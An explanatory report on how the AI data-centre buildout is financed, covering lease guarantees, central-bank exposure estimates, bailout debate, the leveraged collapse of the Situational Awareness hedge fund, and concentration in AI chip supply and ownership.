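Meta might keep paying rent on a site it hardly needs rather than pay $10.5 billion to leave, which is part of why the guarantee is valuable to lenders. The guarantee is worth much less if Meta is in financial trouble, or if the site loses value after the sixteenth year while the venture still owes money.

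A loss of half the value is conceivable. Buildings and power lines last far longer than AI chips, but few companies could use a two-gigawatt campus in rural Louisiana. If Meta no longer wanted it because demand for AI had fallen, those companies would probably be cutting back too.

PIMCO invests on behalf of pension funds, insurers and ordinary savers, so some of a bondholder's loss would reach people who have never heard of Hyperion. Meta is also an unusually strong tenant. Many other data centres have weaker ones, and the debt behind them is riskier. The US central bank, the Federal Reserve, found that high-yield bond funds, life insurers and business development companies hold the riskier parts of it, along with other private lending funds. (Business development companies are funds that lend to smaller businesses, and many of them sell shares to the public.)

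### Borrowing on a supplier's name

A neocloud or a young lab pays more to borrow than Meta does because lenders think it more likely to default. Roughly, a lender wants:

interest rate ≈ return on a safe loan + (chance of default in a year × share of the loan lost in a default)

Suppose a borrower has an 8% chance of defaulting in any year, and a lender could earn 4.5% safely. If the lender expects to lose 60% of the loan in a default, it will ask for about 4.5% + 8% × 60% = 9.3%. If a richer company promises to cover most of the loss, so that the lender would lose only 10% of the loan, the rate falls to 4.5% + 8% × 10% = 5.3%. On a $10 billion loan, the borrower saves $400 million a year.

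The risk has moved to the guarantor, which can expect to pay out 8% × 50% × $10 billion, or $400 million, in an average year. A bank would charge for taking on that risk, but a chip maker may give the guarantee cheaply or for nothing because it wants the sale. At Nvidia's margins, selling $10 billion of chips leaves about $7 billion after production costs, which would cover many average years of payouts.

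Suppliers and cloud companies reduce the risk of lending to data-centre businesses in several ways. In August 2025 Google agreed to cover up to $3.2 billion of the lease payments that Fluidstack, a neocloud, had promised to TeraWulf, a data-centre owner. In return, Google got the right to buy about 14% of TeraWulf. The next month Nvidia agreed that, until April 2032, it would buy any computing capacity CoreWeave could not sell to others. Chip makers also often guarantee the resale value of chips that a neocloud or a lab uses as security for a loan, according to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), an account of the Federal Reserve's findings in the Chinese business daily Yicai. A lender that can seize the chips and be sure of a minimum price for them will accept a lower interest rate.

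Such a guarantee tends to come due when the guarantor's own business is weak. A glut of chips lowers the price of used ones and reduces orders for new ones, so Nvidia would be paying out on its guarantees while its own sales fell. If it also owned shares in the borrower, as it does in CoreWeave and OpenAI, those would be falling too. The lender in the example has some reason to ask for more than 5.3%, because the guarantor and the borrower could get into difficulty together.

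In August 2026 Nvidia and OpenAI discussed guarantees of nearly $250 billion, more than eight times Nvidia's $30 billion share of OpenAI's February funding round. If OpenAI borrowed that much, each percentage point the guarantees took off its interest rate would save it about $2.5 billion a year. But Nvidia would have to put in new money if OpenAI failed to pay, whereas as a shareholder it can lose only what it has already invested.

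### The Federal Reserve's $3 trillion

The Federal Reserve first examined these arrangements closely in its Financial Stability Report of 13 November 2026, which covered Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. The seven companies had signed more than $1 trillion of leases that had not yet begun. They had also made more than $2 trillion of other commitments through residual value guarantees and take-or-pay contracts, which oblige a buyer to pay whether or not it uses what it ordered. These figures are from Lichtenberg (2026), *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*.

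The same companies' ordinary debt is about $800 billion, though accounts differ on whether it had passed that level by June or would do so by the end of the year. The Fed warns that the two figures are "not directly comparable", so adding them to get $3.8 trillion does not give the total the companies owe.

One is that the $3 trillion is undiscounted, so a dollar due in 2040 counts the same as a dollar due tomorrow. A lease at $1 billion a year for 15 years adds $15 billion to the total. At an interest rate of 5%, a company could cover all of those payments by setting aside about $10.4 billion today.

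Some of the promises may also never cost anything. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, called the $3 trillion a "potential maximum nominal value". Meta pays on its Hyperion guarantee only if it leaves the campus and the campus has lost enough value. If it stays, it pays rent. It can't owe both the full guarantee and fifteen more years of rent on the same campus, but a total of maximum amounts can count both.

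The companies also get something for most of this money. A borrower has already received what it owes, while a company that has signed a future lease will get the use of a building in exchange for its rent. How bad a deal the lease is depends on what the building can earn once the lease starts. Developers often borrow against leases, so adding a tenant's lease to the developer's loan counts much of the same data centre twice.

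These promises still carry the main danger of debt, because a company that has signed a take-or-pay contract can't cut its spending quickly when sales fall. The Fed also thought that large technology companies might end up absorbing the losses of weaker firms they had supported, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). The large companies' real exposure would then be greater than their balance sheets suggest.

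The largest US bank holding companies have close to $1 trillion of exposure to this business. The figure includes lending to large technology companies, utilities, data-centre developers, special-purpose vehicles and private credit funds. Many of those borrowers are sound, so the figure is a poor guide to how much the banks might lose. The Fed described the banking system as sound and resilient, and its annual stress test covers these exposures.

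The speed of the borrowing is probably more worrying than the level. Companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt tied to advanced computing by October 2026, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. Its share of new investment-grade debt from non-financial companies rose from less than 6% in 2023 to about 31% in 2026. This boom looked safer than the telecommunications boom because the biggest cloud companies had large cash flows, but those cash flows are no longer enough to keep them from borrowing heavily.

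Barr also worried that the opacity of the arrangements can make a sell-off worse when investors become fearful, because "it is hard to know where risk resides". A fund that can't tell which of its holdings depend on a failing tenant may sell all of them.

### Two different estimates of $4 trillion

Within two weeks, two more central banks published their own totals, and both came to about $4 trillion. They measured different things.

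| Central bank | Companies | What the total includes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | Alphabet, Amazon, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle | Leases not yet begun, take-or-pay contracts, residual value guarantees | More than $3 trillion |
| European Central Bank | The same seven and Anthropic | Commitments that are off the balance sheet | More than $4 trillion |
| Bank of England | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, SpaceX | Existing debt, leases, purchase commitments, guarantees, backup facilities | Slightly more than $4 trillion |

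The European Central Bank (ECB) excluded existing debt. It added Anthropic, whose compute commitments may account for much of the gap between the ECB's total and the Fed's, though the two also used different methods. The Bank of England included existing debt, as EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) explains, and called its total a potential exposure. Its list of companies, given in Faisal's *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (2026), includes SpaceX but not Anthropic or any chip makers. Because the $4 trillion total includes existing debt, the off-balance-sheet commitments alone must be lower. Most of the companies appear in all three totals, so adding the totals would count the same contracts two or three times.

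ECB economists argue that companies' promises to pay for data centres and chips are "debt-like in economic terms". They expect debt from the building boom to move gradually onto the companies' balance sheets and hurt their credit ratings if earnings disappoint. Lichtenberg compares this with December 2007, when Citigroup said it would take back $49 billion of assets from its off-balance-sheet investment vehicles to avoid downgrades and forced sales. A sponsor may pay more than its contracts require because letting a vehicle fail would damage its own credit.

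The comparison has limits. Citigroup's vehicles held long-term assets but borrowed for short periods, so they were in trouble as soon as lenders stopped renewing their loans. Hyperion's bonds are long-term, and their holders can't demand repayment at short notice. Trouble in data-centre debt would probably build more slowly, as leases ended and developers looked for new loans.

The ECB does not expect a fall in AI asset prices to hurt European banks much directly, but its *Financial Stability Review* (2026) says they could still suffer through their close links with investment funds, insurers and other lenders outside banking. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and more likely to carry stress from one market to another.

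Markets had a partial test that month. Companies in the Nasdaq index lost more than $4 trillion in market value in a single week, and Nvidia, whose chief executive had just resigned, led the price swings in AI shares. Prices then partly recovered, and Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reported that the Bank of England saw only limited effects on other markets. Earlier in November the ECB's president, Lagarde (2026), had told members of the European Parliament that heavy bond sales had raised the large technology companies' borrowing costs but had not significantly affected European government bond yields. This is mildly reassuring, but share prices can fall a long way without anyone missing a payment. The harder test will come when a large tenant can't or won't pay its rent.

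### Would governments step in?

The public argument about a government rescue began in November 2025. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said at a Wall Street Journal event that a government "backstop" could help finance AI infrastructure by making borrowing cheaper. Friar withdrew the remark the same day and said OpenAI was not seeking a backstop. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not bail out companies that make bad business decisions.

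OpenAI had asked for other kinds of help in an October 2025 letter to the White House science office. It proposed extending a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, server makers and parts for the electricity grid, and suggested grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers in the supply chain. Altman distinguished guarantees for American chip factories, which OpenAI had discussed with the government, from guarantees for OpenAI's own data centres. The distinction is real, but cheaper chips and servers would help OpenAI too, and a tax credit for data centres would reduce how much their owners had to borrow.

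David Sacks, the White House adviser, answered that there would be no federal bailout for AI. He wrote that the country had at least five major frontier companies, and that if one failed, others would take its place.

There is a good argument against rescuing a lab, because customers can switch to another model and a bankrupt company's data centres don't disappear. WorldCom's network kept running while the company went through bankruptcy in 2002, and the government let its shareholders and many of its lenders take their losses. This argument is less convincing for a company that has guaranteed other companies' debts. In September 2008 the US government let the investment bank Lehman Brothers fail, then the next day rescued the insurer AIG with a loan of $85 billion. AIG had sold banks around the world protection against losses on mortgage investments, and its failure would have hit them all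 at once.

No technology company is in AIG's position today. The largest earn enormous profits from other businesses, and their promises come due over many years. But the more a few strong companies guarantee the debts of weaker ones, the harder it becomes to let a guarantor fail. People who think these companies are too important to fail can also point to the government's use of AI in defence and to how much recent economic growth has come from building data centres.

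The Open Markets Institute, a research group that campaigns against monopolies, opposes bailouts. The usual economic objection is that bailouts encourage the risks they are meant to contain. Lenders who expect a rescue expect to lose less in a default, so they charge a lower rate, as they do when a supplier gives a guarantee. The borrower then builds more than it otherwise would. A rescue would also protect shareholders and lenders who had been paid to take the risk.

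Lenders sometimes rely on a government guarantee even when officials deny that it exists. For years US officials said that the government did not guarantee the debts of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that financed much of the country's housing. Investors still lent to them at low interest rates, and in September 2008 the government took control of both companies and protected their bondholders.

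As a middle course, governments could protect the banks and let the owners and lenders behind individual data centres lose money. That would be easier now than in 2008 if central banks are right that the banks are sound, but life insurers and pension savers would still lose money. It might also strengthen the largest technology companies, since they could buy the empty sites cheaply. Governments could also help without calling it a rescue, by widening a tax credit or renting computing capacity that nobody else wanted. Voters would be less likely to notice this than a loan to a failing company, but it could still move part of the cost from investors to the public.

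## Which investment funds are built around the arrival of AGI?

Most lenders behind a data centre only need the tenant to keep paying rent. Some investors have made a much bigger bet: that AGI will arrive soon, and that whoever owns the chips, the power supply and the labs by then will make a fortune. The best-known example is Situational Awareness LP, a hedge fund that grew out of an essay. (Hedge funds take money from institutions and wealthy people, and they can borrow heavily and bet on prices falling.)

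### An essay becomes a fund

Leopold Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI in 2023 to work on controlling AI systems far more capable than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, saying he had leaked internal information. Aschenbrenner said the real reason was a memo he had written calling the company's security badly inadequate, but OpenAI denied that the memo led to his firing. Two months later he published *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead*, a 165-page essay. In it he argued that AI had improved predictably as developers used more data and compute, that this trend would lead to AGI and then to superintelligence, and that the United States had to stay ahead of China.

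The investment thesis follows from the essay: if AGI needs enormous amounts of compute, the companies that sell chips, electricity and data-centre space should profit whichever lab wins. Aschenbrenner chose a hedge fund over a venture capital fund because he thought only the world's most liquid markets were big enough for the bet, according to *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy* (Goldman, 2025). He said "you could maybe make 100x" if markets priced in AGI tomorrow.

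He announced the firm in a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The first backers were Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. Friedman and Gross both later took senior AI jobs at Meta. Carl Shulman, a researcher well known in AI safety, became director of research.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's hedge fund managed more than $1.5 billion by October 2025. Early in 2026 it reported about $5.5 billion of US holdings, the largest of them in Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells. It also owned shares in CoreWeave and in Bitcoin miners whose sites already had large power connections (Goldman, 2026, *Why Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI hedge fund is betting big on power companies*). It bet against companies it expected AI to hurt by taking short positions, which gain when a share price falls. Its reported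 US holdings were $20.24 billion at the end of June 2026.

How large the whole fund became is less clear. Some accounts say more than $20 billion and others $45 billion. It had about $10 billion left after losing 67% in July, so if nobody added or withdrew money that month, it started July with:

$10 billion ÷ 0.33 ≈ $30 billion

The published figures may describe different dates, or one of them may include borrowed money.

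### Leverage and margin calls

Leverage means investing with borrowed money. Suppose a fund has $100 from its investors, borrows $200, and buys $300 of shares. If the shares rise or fall 10%, the investors gain or lose 30%.

When a fund borrows from a bank to buy shares, the bank holds the shares as security. It might require the fund's own money to make up at least 30% of their value, for example. If prices fall enough to breach that minimum, the bank makes a margin call, which is a demand for more cash or a smaller loan. A fund without spare cash has to sell shares, and a large sale can push prices down further.

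| | Shares | Debt | Investors' money | Investors' money as a share of holdings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $300.0 | $200.0 | $100.0 | 33% |
| Prices fall 10% | $270.0 | $200.0 | $70.0 | 26% |
| The fund sells $36.7 of shares | $233.3 | $163.3 | $70.0 | 30% |
| The sale pushes prices down 5% | $221.7 | $163.3 | $58.3 | 26% |
| The fund sells another $27.2 | $194.4 | $136.1 | $58.3 | 30% |

Prices have fallen 14.5% in total, and the investors have lost 42%. Sosnick (2026), in *Awareness of a Leveraged Situation*, thinks this kind of loop occurred at Situational Awareness, whose positions were too large and concentrated to sell quietly.

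In July 2026 traders grew nervous about AI spending, and some of the fund's favoured memory-chip shares fell by 30%. The software shares it had shorted rose, so it lost money on those too. Rivals worked out what it owned and bet against those shares, expecting that it would be forced to sell. Aschenbrenner compared the result to a bank run, "vulnerability begetting more vulnerability", according to Roytburg (2026) in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*.

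On 30 July the hedge fund firm Citadel bought most of the public holdings of Aschenbrenner's fund at more than 10% below market value. According to 张, in *华尔街“AI股神”7月单月亏67%，清仓后致信道歉*, the holdings were worth about $16 billion and changed hands in less than 36 hours. The discount therefore probably cost the fund more than $1.6 billion. Aschenbrenner used the cash to repay his lenders. He had also agreed to sell $3.5 billion of Anthropic shares to a group led by the venture firms Greenoaks and Sequoia, but pulled out the next morning.

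The Wall Street Journal reported that the fund had borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of its own on these bets. If that had been true of the whole portfolio, a fall of 20% to 25% would have wiped out the fund. It survived, so its overall leverage was probably lower. Part of its money was in private companies, whose shares banks would not lend against.

Brown (2026), in *Hedge fund's 439% return should have been the warning*, argues that the fund's earlier success was itself evidence of too much risk. The argument relies on a result that John Kelly of Bell Labs worked out in 1956. In a common simplified form:

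typical yearly growth ≈ leverage × edge − (leverage² × volatility²) ÷ 2

The edge is the average return above the interest on cash, and volatility is how much prices swing. Volatility reduces growth in proportion to the square of leverage, so beyond some point more borrowing makes a fund grow more slowly. Brown generously assumes an edge of 40% a year and volatility of 50%. The best leverage is then 1.6, and the fund typically grows by 17% in half a year. By the same formula, it would grow by only about 4% at a leverage of 3 and shrink by about 18% at a leverage of 4, even though the investor was right about AI.

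On Brown's assumptions, a 439% gain in six months would happen less than once in a century at the best leverage. Those assumptions are illustrative, and Brown was writing after the crash, when the danger was easier to see. Still, the fund had no chief risk officer and was looking for one in November.

### What the fund's returns mean

Situational Awareness lost 65% after fees in the third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year to September, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel*. Both figures can be true because the fund had risen so much before July. An investor who put in $1.00 in January had $1.885 at the end of September. That was the 35% left after the third-quarter loss, so at the end of June the investor had:

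$1.885 ÷ 0.35 ≈ $5.39

The fund therefore stood at about 5.4 times its January value, which matches the 439% gain Aschenbrenner reported in a letter on 24 July. (This is the value of each dollar invested since January. The fund's total size also grew because new money came in.)

People who joined later did much worse. The fund was up about 270% at the end of May, so an investor who joined then had about half of their money left by the end of September (1.885 ÷ 3.70 ≈ 0.51). Sosnick mentions inflows of as much as $20 billion during the fund's rapid growth, so much of its investors' money may have arrived too late for most of the gains. In the July letter, Aschenbrenner suggested it was a good time to add funds, six days before he sold to Citadel.

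The fund's reported holdings fell even further than its value, from $20.24 billion at the end of June to $1.58 billion at the end of September. These figures come from Form 13F, which large investment managers file every quarter with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. The 92% drop doesn't mean the fund lost 92%, because selling shares also reduces reported holdings. If a fund sells all its shares for their full value of $300 and repays a $200 loan, its reported holdings fall to zero, but its investors still have $100.

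Beren (2026) explains in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI Fund Cut Its Reported Holdings 92% in One Quarter* that the form also omitted the fund's cash, its short positions and its stake in Anthropic, which was still private, because it covers only US-listed holdings that gain when prices rise. The form counts an option at the full value of the underlying shares, whatever the option cost. The fund's call options (rights to buy shares at a set price) on Bloom Energy therefore appeared as $389 million, although the fund may have paid a small fraction of that.

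### After the crash

张 reported in *“AI股神”致信投资者* that the fund stayed open and that many early investors could not withdraw their money until at least September. In his letter at the end of July, Aschenbrenner took full responsibility and promised not to borrow from banks again to enlarge his bets. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value* that the fund was making a new $400 million bet by 6 August.

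Jane Street, a trading firm that had invested in Situational Awareness as well as directly in Anthropic and CoreWeave, lost about $15 billion in July, its first losing month in about a decade. *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month* (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez, 2026) attributed part of the loss to Situational Awareness's fall and bad bets in Asian shares. Jane Street could afford the loss, having made more than $40 billion in net trading revenue since January. The SEC then sent subpoenas to banks about the fund's trading, as *SEC subpoenas Wall Street banks over Situational Awareness* (Parmar, Doherty and White, 2026) reported. Such an inquiry can end without any accusation, and the fund said it would cooperate.

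In September Aschenbrenner returned to the market with several hundred million dollars of options that the fund paid for in full. 杨 explains in *67%暴跌后卷土重来！AI投资明星Aschenbrenner重回市场* that the fund could lose no more than it had paid, so no bank could make a margin call. Options still magnify gains and losses, and a buyer can lose the full amount paid if the share price never reaches the agreed level.

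The fund also held $441 million of shares in SharonAI, an Australian neocloud, at the end of September. The shares fell 58% in October, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff*. The fund would have lost about $256 million if it kept them all, but whether it did is not publicly known.

By November, less than four months after promising to stop borrowing, Aschenbrenner was talking to banks about a relaunch that could include leverage. Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* reports that he might raise money in 2027, but that neither the fundraising nor the leverage was final. He told investors his new rule was "Volatility, yes; existential risk, even if we are totally wrong, never." According to BigGo Finance's *Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness Posts 65% Q3 Loss* (2026), he wrote in his letter that he would make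 Anthropic stock his largest position even if he were building his portfolio from scratch, and predicted that the leading labs would end 2027 with annualised revenue above $1 trillion.

Brown points out that the private Anthropic stake survived because banks would not lend against it and so could not seize it. But Aschenbrenner came within hours of selling most of it, which suggests that losses on borrowed money can endanger even the assets a fund has not borrowed against.

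### Sovereign, infrastructure and lab funds

MGX is a state-backed investment company in Abu Dhabi. The sovereign wealth fund Mubadala and the AI company G42 founded it in 2024, and its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. MGX has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's xAI, so it stands to gain whichever of the three does best. It was also one of the first equity investors in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project, reportedly investing about $7 billion. The UAE needs American permission to buy advanced chips, so these investments may bring it American goodwill as well as profit.

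MGX also helped to found the AI Infrastructure Partnership in September 2024, with Microsoft, the asset manager BlackRock and Global Infrastructure Partners, which BlackRock was buying. Nvidia and xAI joined in 2025. The partnership aimed to raise $30 billion from investors and reach $100 billion with debt. In October 2025 it agreed to buy Aligned Data Centers for about $40 billion. At full size it would own $3.33 of assets for every dollar of its investors' money, close to the leverage reported for Situational Awareness. But data centres have no daily market price and their debt usually runs for years, so a bad month for AI shares would not force the partnership to sell.

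SoftBank has a leveraged stake in a single lab. By the end of 2025 it had invested $34.6 billion in OpenAI and owned about 11%. It raised some of the money by borrowing and by selling its Nvidia shares for $5.8 billion. In February 2026 it promised OpenAI another $30 billion, and in March it arranged a one-year, $40 billion bridge loan, mostly to fund that investment. SoftBank's policy in normal times is to keep its net debt below 25% of the value of its holdings. A company with $100 of holdings and $20 of net debt has a ratio of 20%, but if the holdings lose 30% of their value, the ratio rises to 29%. OpenAI's shares get a new price only when someone buys them, so SoftBank's ratio could look healthy for some time after demand for AI had weakened.

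The labs' own funds are much smaller. OpenAI launched its Startup Fund in 2021 and raised $175 million for it from Microsoft and other outside investors. Sam Altman personally owned the fund's management company until 2024, an arrangement OpenAI called temporary. Anthropic's counterpart is the $100 million Anthology Fund, whose money comes from Menlo Ventures, a large investor in Anthropic. These funds give a lab early contact with companies that may build on its models, but those companies can still use a rival's models. The OpenAI fund backed the maker of the coding tool Cursor, which became a major customer of Anthropic.

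### Anthropic's early investors and FTX's shares

Anthropic's first funding came largely from people worried about AI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has funded work on existential risk for years, led its $124 million round in May 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and one of the largest donors to AI safety research, also invested.

Sam Bankman-Fried led Anthropic's next funding round, of $580 million, in April 2022. He ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and supported effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has shaped much of AI safety. His companies invested about $500 million for roughly 8% of Anthropic. FTX went bankrupt that November, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of stealing customers' money.

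FTX's bankruptcy estate sold its Anthropic shares in two batches in 2024, for $884 million and $452 million, and used the proceeds to help repay customers and other creditors. The largest buyer was a company owned by Mubadala, which paid about $500 million. Jane Street also bought some. Anthropic had ruled out selling to Saudi Arabia on national security grounds. The government of Abu Dhabi, which owns Mubadala, therefore acquired part of a stake that a donor concerned about AI risk had bought with stolen money. The estate received about 2.7 times what FTX had paid, but investors valued Anthropic at about $18 billion then and at $965 billion in May 2026. Even after dilution, the shares would probably be worth tens of billions today.

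### Do the stakes change what investors say?

Critics say a fund that profits from fast AI progress has a reason to promote it. Goldman reported that many AI safety researchers felt Aschenbrenner had turned their warnings into a sales pitch, and that a former strategist in the effective altruism movement said talk of a race to AGI could help bring one about. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson admired Aschenbrenner's essay but worried that people who wanted to speed up AI would use it, whatever Aschenbrenner believed. But his friend Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, described the fund as a way to earn a credible voice in finance by backing a sincere belief. Aschenbrenner has invested nearly all of his own wealth in the fund.

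The timing gives some support to Douglas's view. Aschenbrenner had presented similar ideas at an OpenAI staff meeting before he had a fund to promote, and his complaints about the company's security did not help him there. But he launched the fund alongside the essay, and some colleagues suspected that he had been preparing it while still at OpenAI.

There is better evidence that Aschenbrenner's opinions can influence the market he invests in. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong, cheap model in January 2025 and AI shares fell, a large technology fund reportedly held on to its shares after an analyst said, "Leopold says it's fine." That account comes from Graham Duncan, who invests in and advises Aschenbrenner's fund, Situational Awareness, so it may be flattering. If it is accurate, Aschenbrenner's public reputation helped support the price of shares like those he was buying.

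Aschenbrenner also has social ties to the labs. In August 2026 he was due to marry Avital Balwit, chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive, and he has hosted gatherings for researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI. Roytburg does not allege that anyone passed Aschenbrenner confidential information, but outsiders have little way to tell whether a forecast is informed or just hopeful.

Tallinn is the clearest counterexample to the critics. In March 2023, while he was an investor in Anthropic, he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, even though a pause could have reduced the value of his stake. One wealthy donor's example doesn't show how most investors behave, though, and someone with SoftBank's debts would find it much harder to ask for a pause.

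Defenders also say that AI profits can pay for safety work. Tallinn and Moskovitz have both given heavily to it, and Moskovitz moved Anthropic shares reportedly worth $500 million into a non-profit vehicle. There is little comparable evidence that Situational Awareness funds safety work, and its public record is mostly about trades and returns. Such funding can also disappear suddenly. Before OpenAI, Aschenbrenner worked at the FTX Future Fund, the charity through which Bankman-Fried funded AI safety research and other causes. He told Patel that "from one day to the next, it was all gone" when FTX failed.

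## How concentrated is the computing power?

Situational Awareness bet that demand for computing power would exceed supply. During a shortage, the companies that make and own the equipment decide who gets access, and most stages of the supply chain have only a few such companies.

### From chip design to the power grid

Nvidia designs most AI chips. In the last quarter of 2025 it accounted for 65.5% of the computing power that the five main designers shipped, according to Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Google had about 22%, and AMD, Amazon and the Chinese company Huawei had the rest.

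The American designers hire other companies, mainly TSMC in Taiwan, to make their chips. TSMC's share of the world's contract chipmaking reached 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung had 5.9% and China's SMIC had 5.4%, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). These shares cover chips of every kind, and TSMC's share of the most advanced AI chips is probably higher. TSMC depends on one Dutch company, ASML, for the machines that print the finest circuits.

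AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory that sit next to the processor and feed it data quickly. Only three companies sell much of it. EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) puts SK hynix at 50% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung at 33% and Micron at 18% (the figures are rounded). SK hynix had held 58% a quarter earlier. 권's *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (2026) reports that the research firm Bernstein estimated from Korean export statistics that Samsung took the lead in the third quarter.

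Most of the finished chips go to five American companies: Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. Epoch AI estimates that they owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

No single supplier dominates the world's electricity, but a data centre can usually connect to only one local grid. Marciniak describes how in West London, where data centres had taken up much of the spare capacity, some housing developers learned from 2022 onwards that they might have to wait until 2037 for a connection. Companies that want to generate their own power also have few suppliers to choose from, since GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries make most of the world's large gas turbines.

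### Owning chips and using them

Epoch AI measures computing power in H100 equivalents, rating each chip by how many 8-bit calculations it can do per second compared with Nvidia's H100. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, for example, count as 2.3 million H100s. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

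In September 2026, Epoch's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* added estimates of how much computing power the five largest American developers use. The table compares this with how much each lab or its parent company owns, in millions of H100 equivalents at the end of 2025.

| Lab | Used by the lab (90% range) | Owned by the lab or its parent |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | Almost none |
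| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | About 5 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | Almost none |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | About 2.3 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | About 0.55 |

OpenAI probably used more computing power than any other lab but owned hardly any of it. Google owned about a quarter of the world's total, but DeepMind used only about a third of that. Google says about half of its machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business, which serves outside companies such as Anthropic as well as business users of Google's Gemini models. Google uses some of the rest for search, advertising and other products. Meta likewise uses many of its chips to choose the posts and advertisements people see.

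The estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic rest on different evidence. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converted at roughly 900 H100-equivalent chips per megawatt. For Anthropic, Epoch relied mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its own investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity. Yet Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only about 42% of OpenAI's. Epoch's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for it because it uses more Google and Amazon chips.

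### Measuring concentration

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. It is the sum of the squared market shares, in percentages:

index = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and ten companies of equal size score 10 × 10² = 1,000. Because the shares are squared, one big company raises the index far more than several small ones with the same combined share. Under American merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

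For the ownership of AI chips, Google's share is about 25% and Meta's about 11.5% (2.3 million out of 20 million). That leaves 34.5% for Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. If they split it equally, each would also have 11.5%, and the five companies would contribute:

25² + 4 × 11.5² = 1,154

SpaceX and the neocloud CoreWeave add about 26 points. The true index is higher, because Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle are not the same size. But it can't be much above 1,600 as long as Google remains the largest owner and every owner outside the top five is smaller than CoreWeave (counting China's companies as one owner).

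| Market | Largest shares | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Contract chipmaking, Q2 2026 | TSMC 72.5%, Samsung 5.9%, SMIC 5.4% | 5,300–5,400 |
| AI chip design, Q4 2025 | Nvidia 65.5%, Google 21.6%, AMD 5.0% | About 4,800 |
| High-bandwidth memory, Q2 2026 | SK hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% | About 3,900 |
| Use among the five labs, end of 2025 | OpenAI 28%, DeepMind 26%, Anthropic 19% | About 2,200 |
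| Ownership of AI chips, end of 2025 | Google 25%, Meta 11.5% | 1,200–1,600 |
| Use by the five labs as a share of all running chips, end of 2025 | OpenAI 11%, DeepMind 10%, Anthropic 7% | At least 325 |

Most of the political argument is about ownership of the chips, which is much less concentrated than their design or manufacture. Ownership may still seem concentrated to a lab that needs a gigawatt of computing capacity at once. Meta, for instance, has no cloud business, so its chips are of little use to a lab looking to rent.

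The concentration figures for use depend heavily on how the market is defined. In a market of only five equal labs, the score would be 2,000, so the score of 2,200 mostly reflects the fact that Epoch counted five. Together, those labs used about 38% of the computing power then running. That estimate assumes new chips take three months to install. If they take six, only about 12 million H100 equivalents were running, and the labs' share was 51%.

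Epoch's data also have gaps. The estimates of use cover only American developers, and the estimates of ownership can't divide roughly a quarter of Nvidia's chips among individual owners, many of them probably neoclouds. Smuggled chips are hard to count, so China's official share of just over 5% is probably too low. Epoch's *AI Chip Owners* attributes a data centre to the technology company behind it even when outside investors own part of it, as they will at Meta's Hyperion campus. It also attributes rented chips to the cloud company, however long the lease. Amazon, for example, owns the chips it has promised to Anthropic but can't easily give them to anyone else until the contract ends.

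### What owners can do with it

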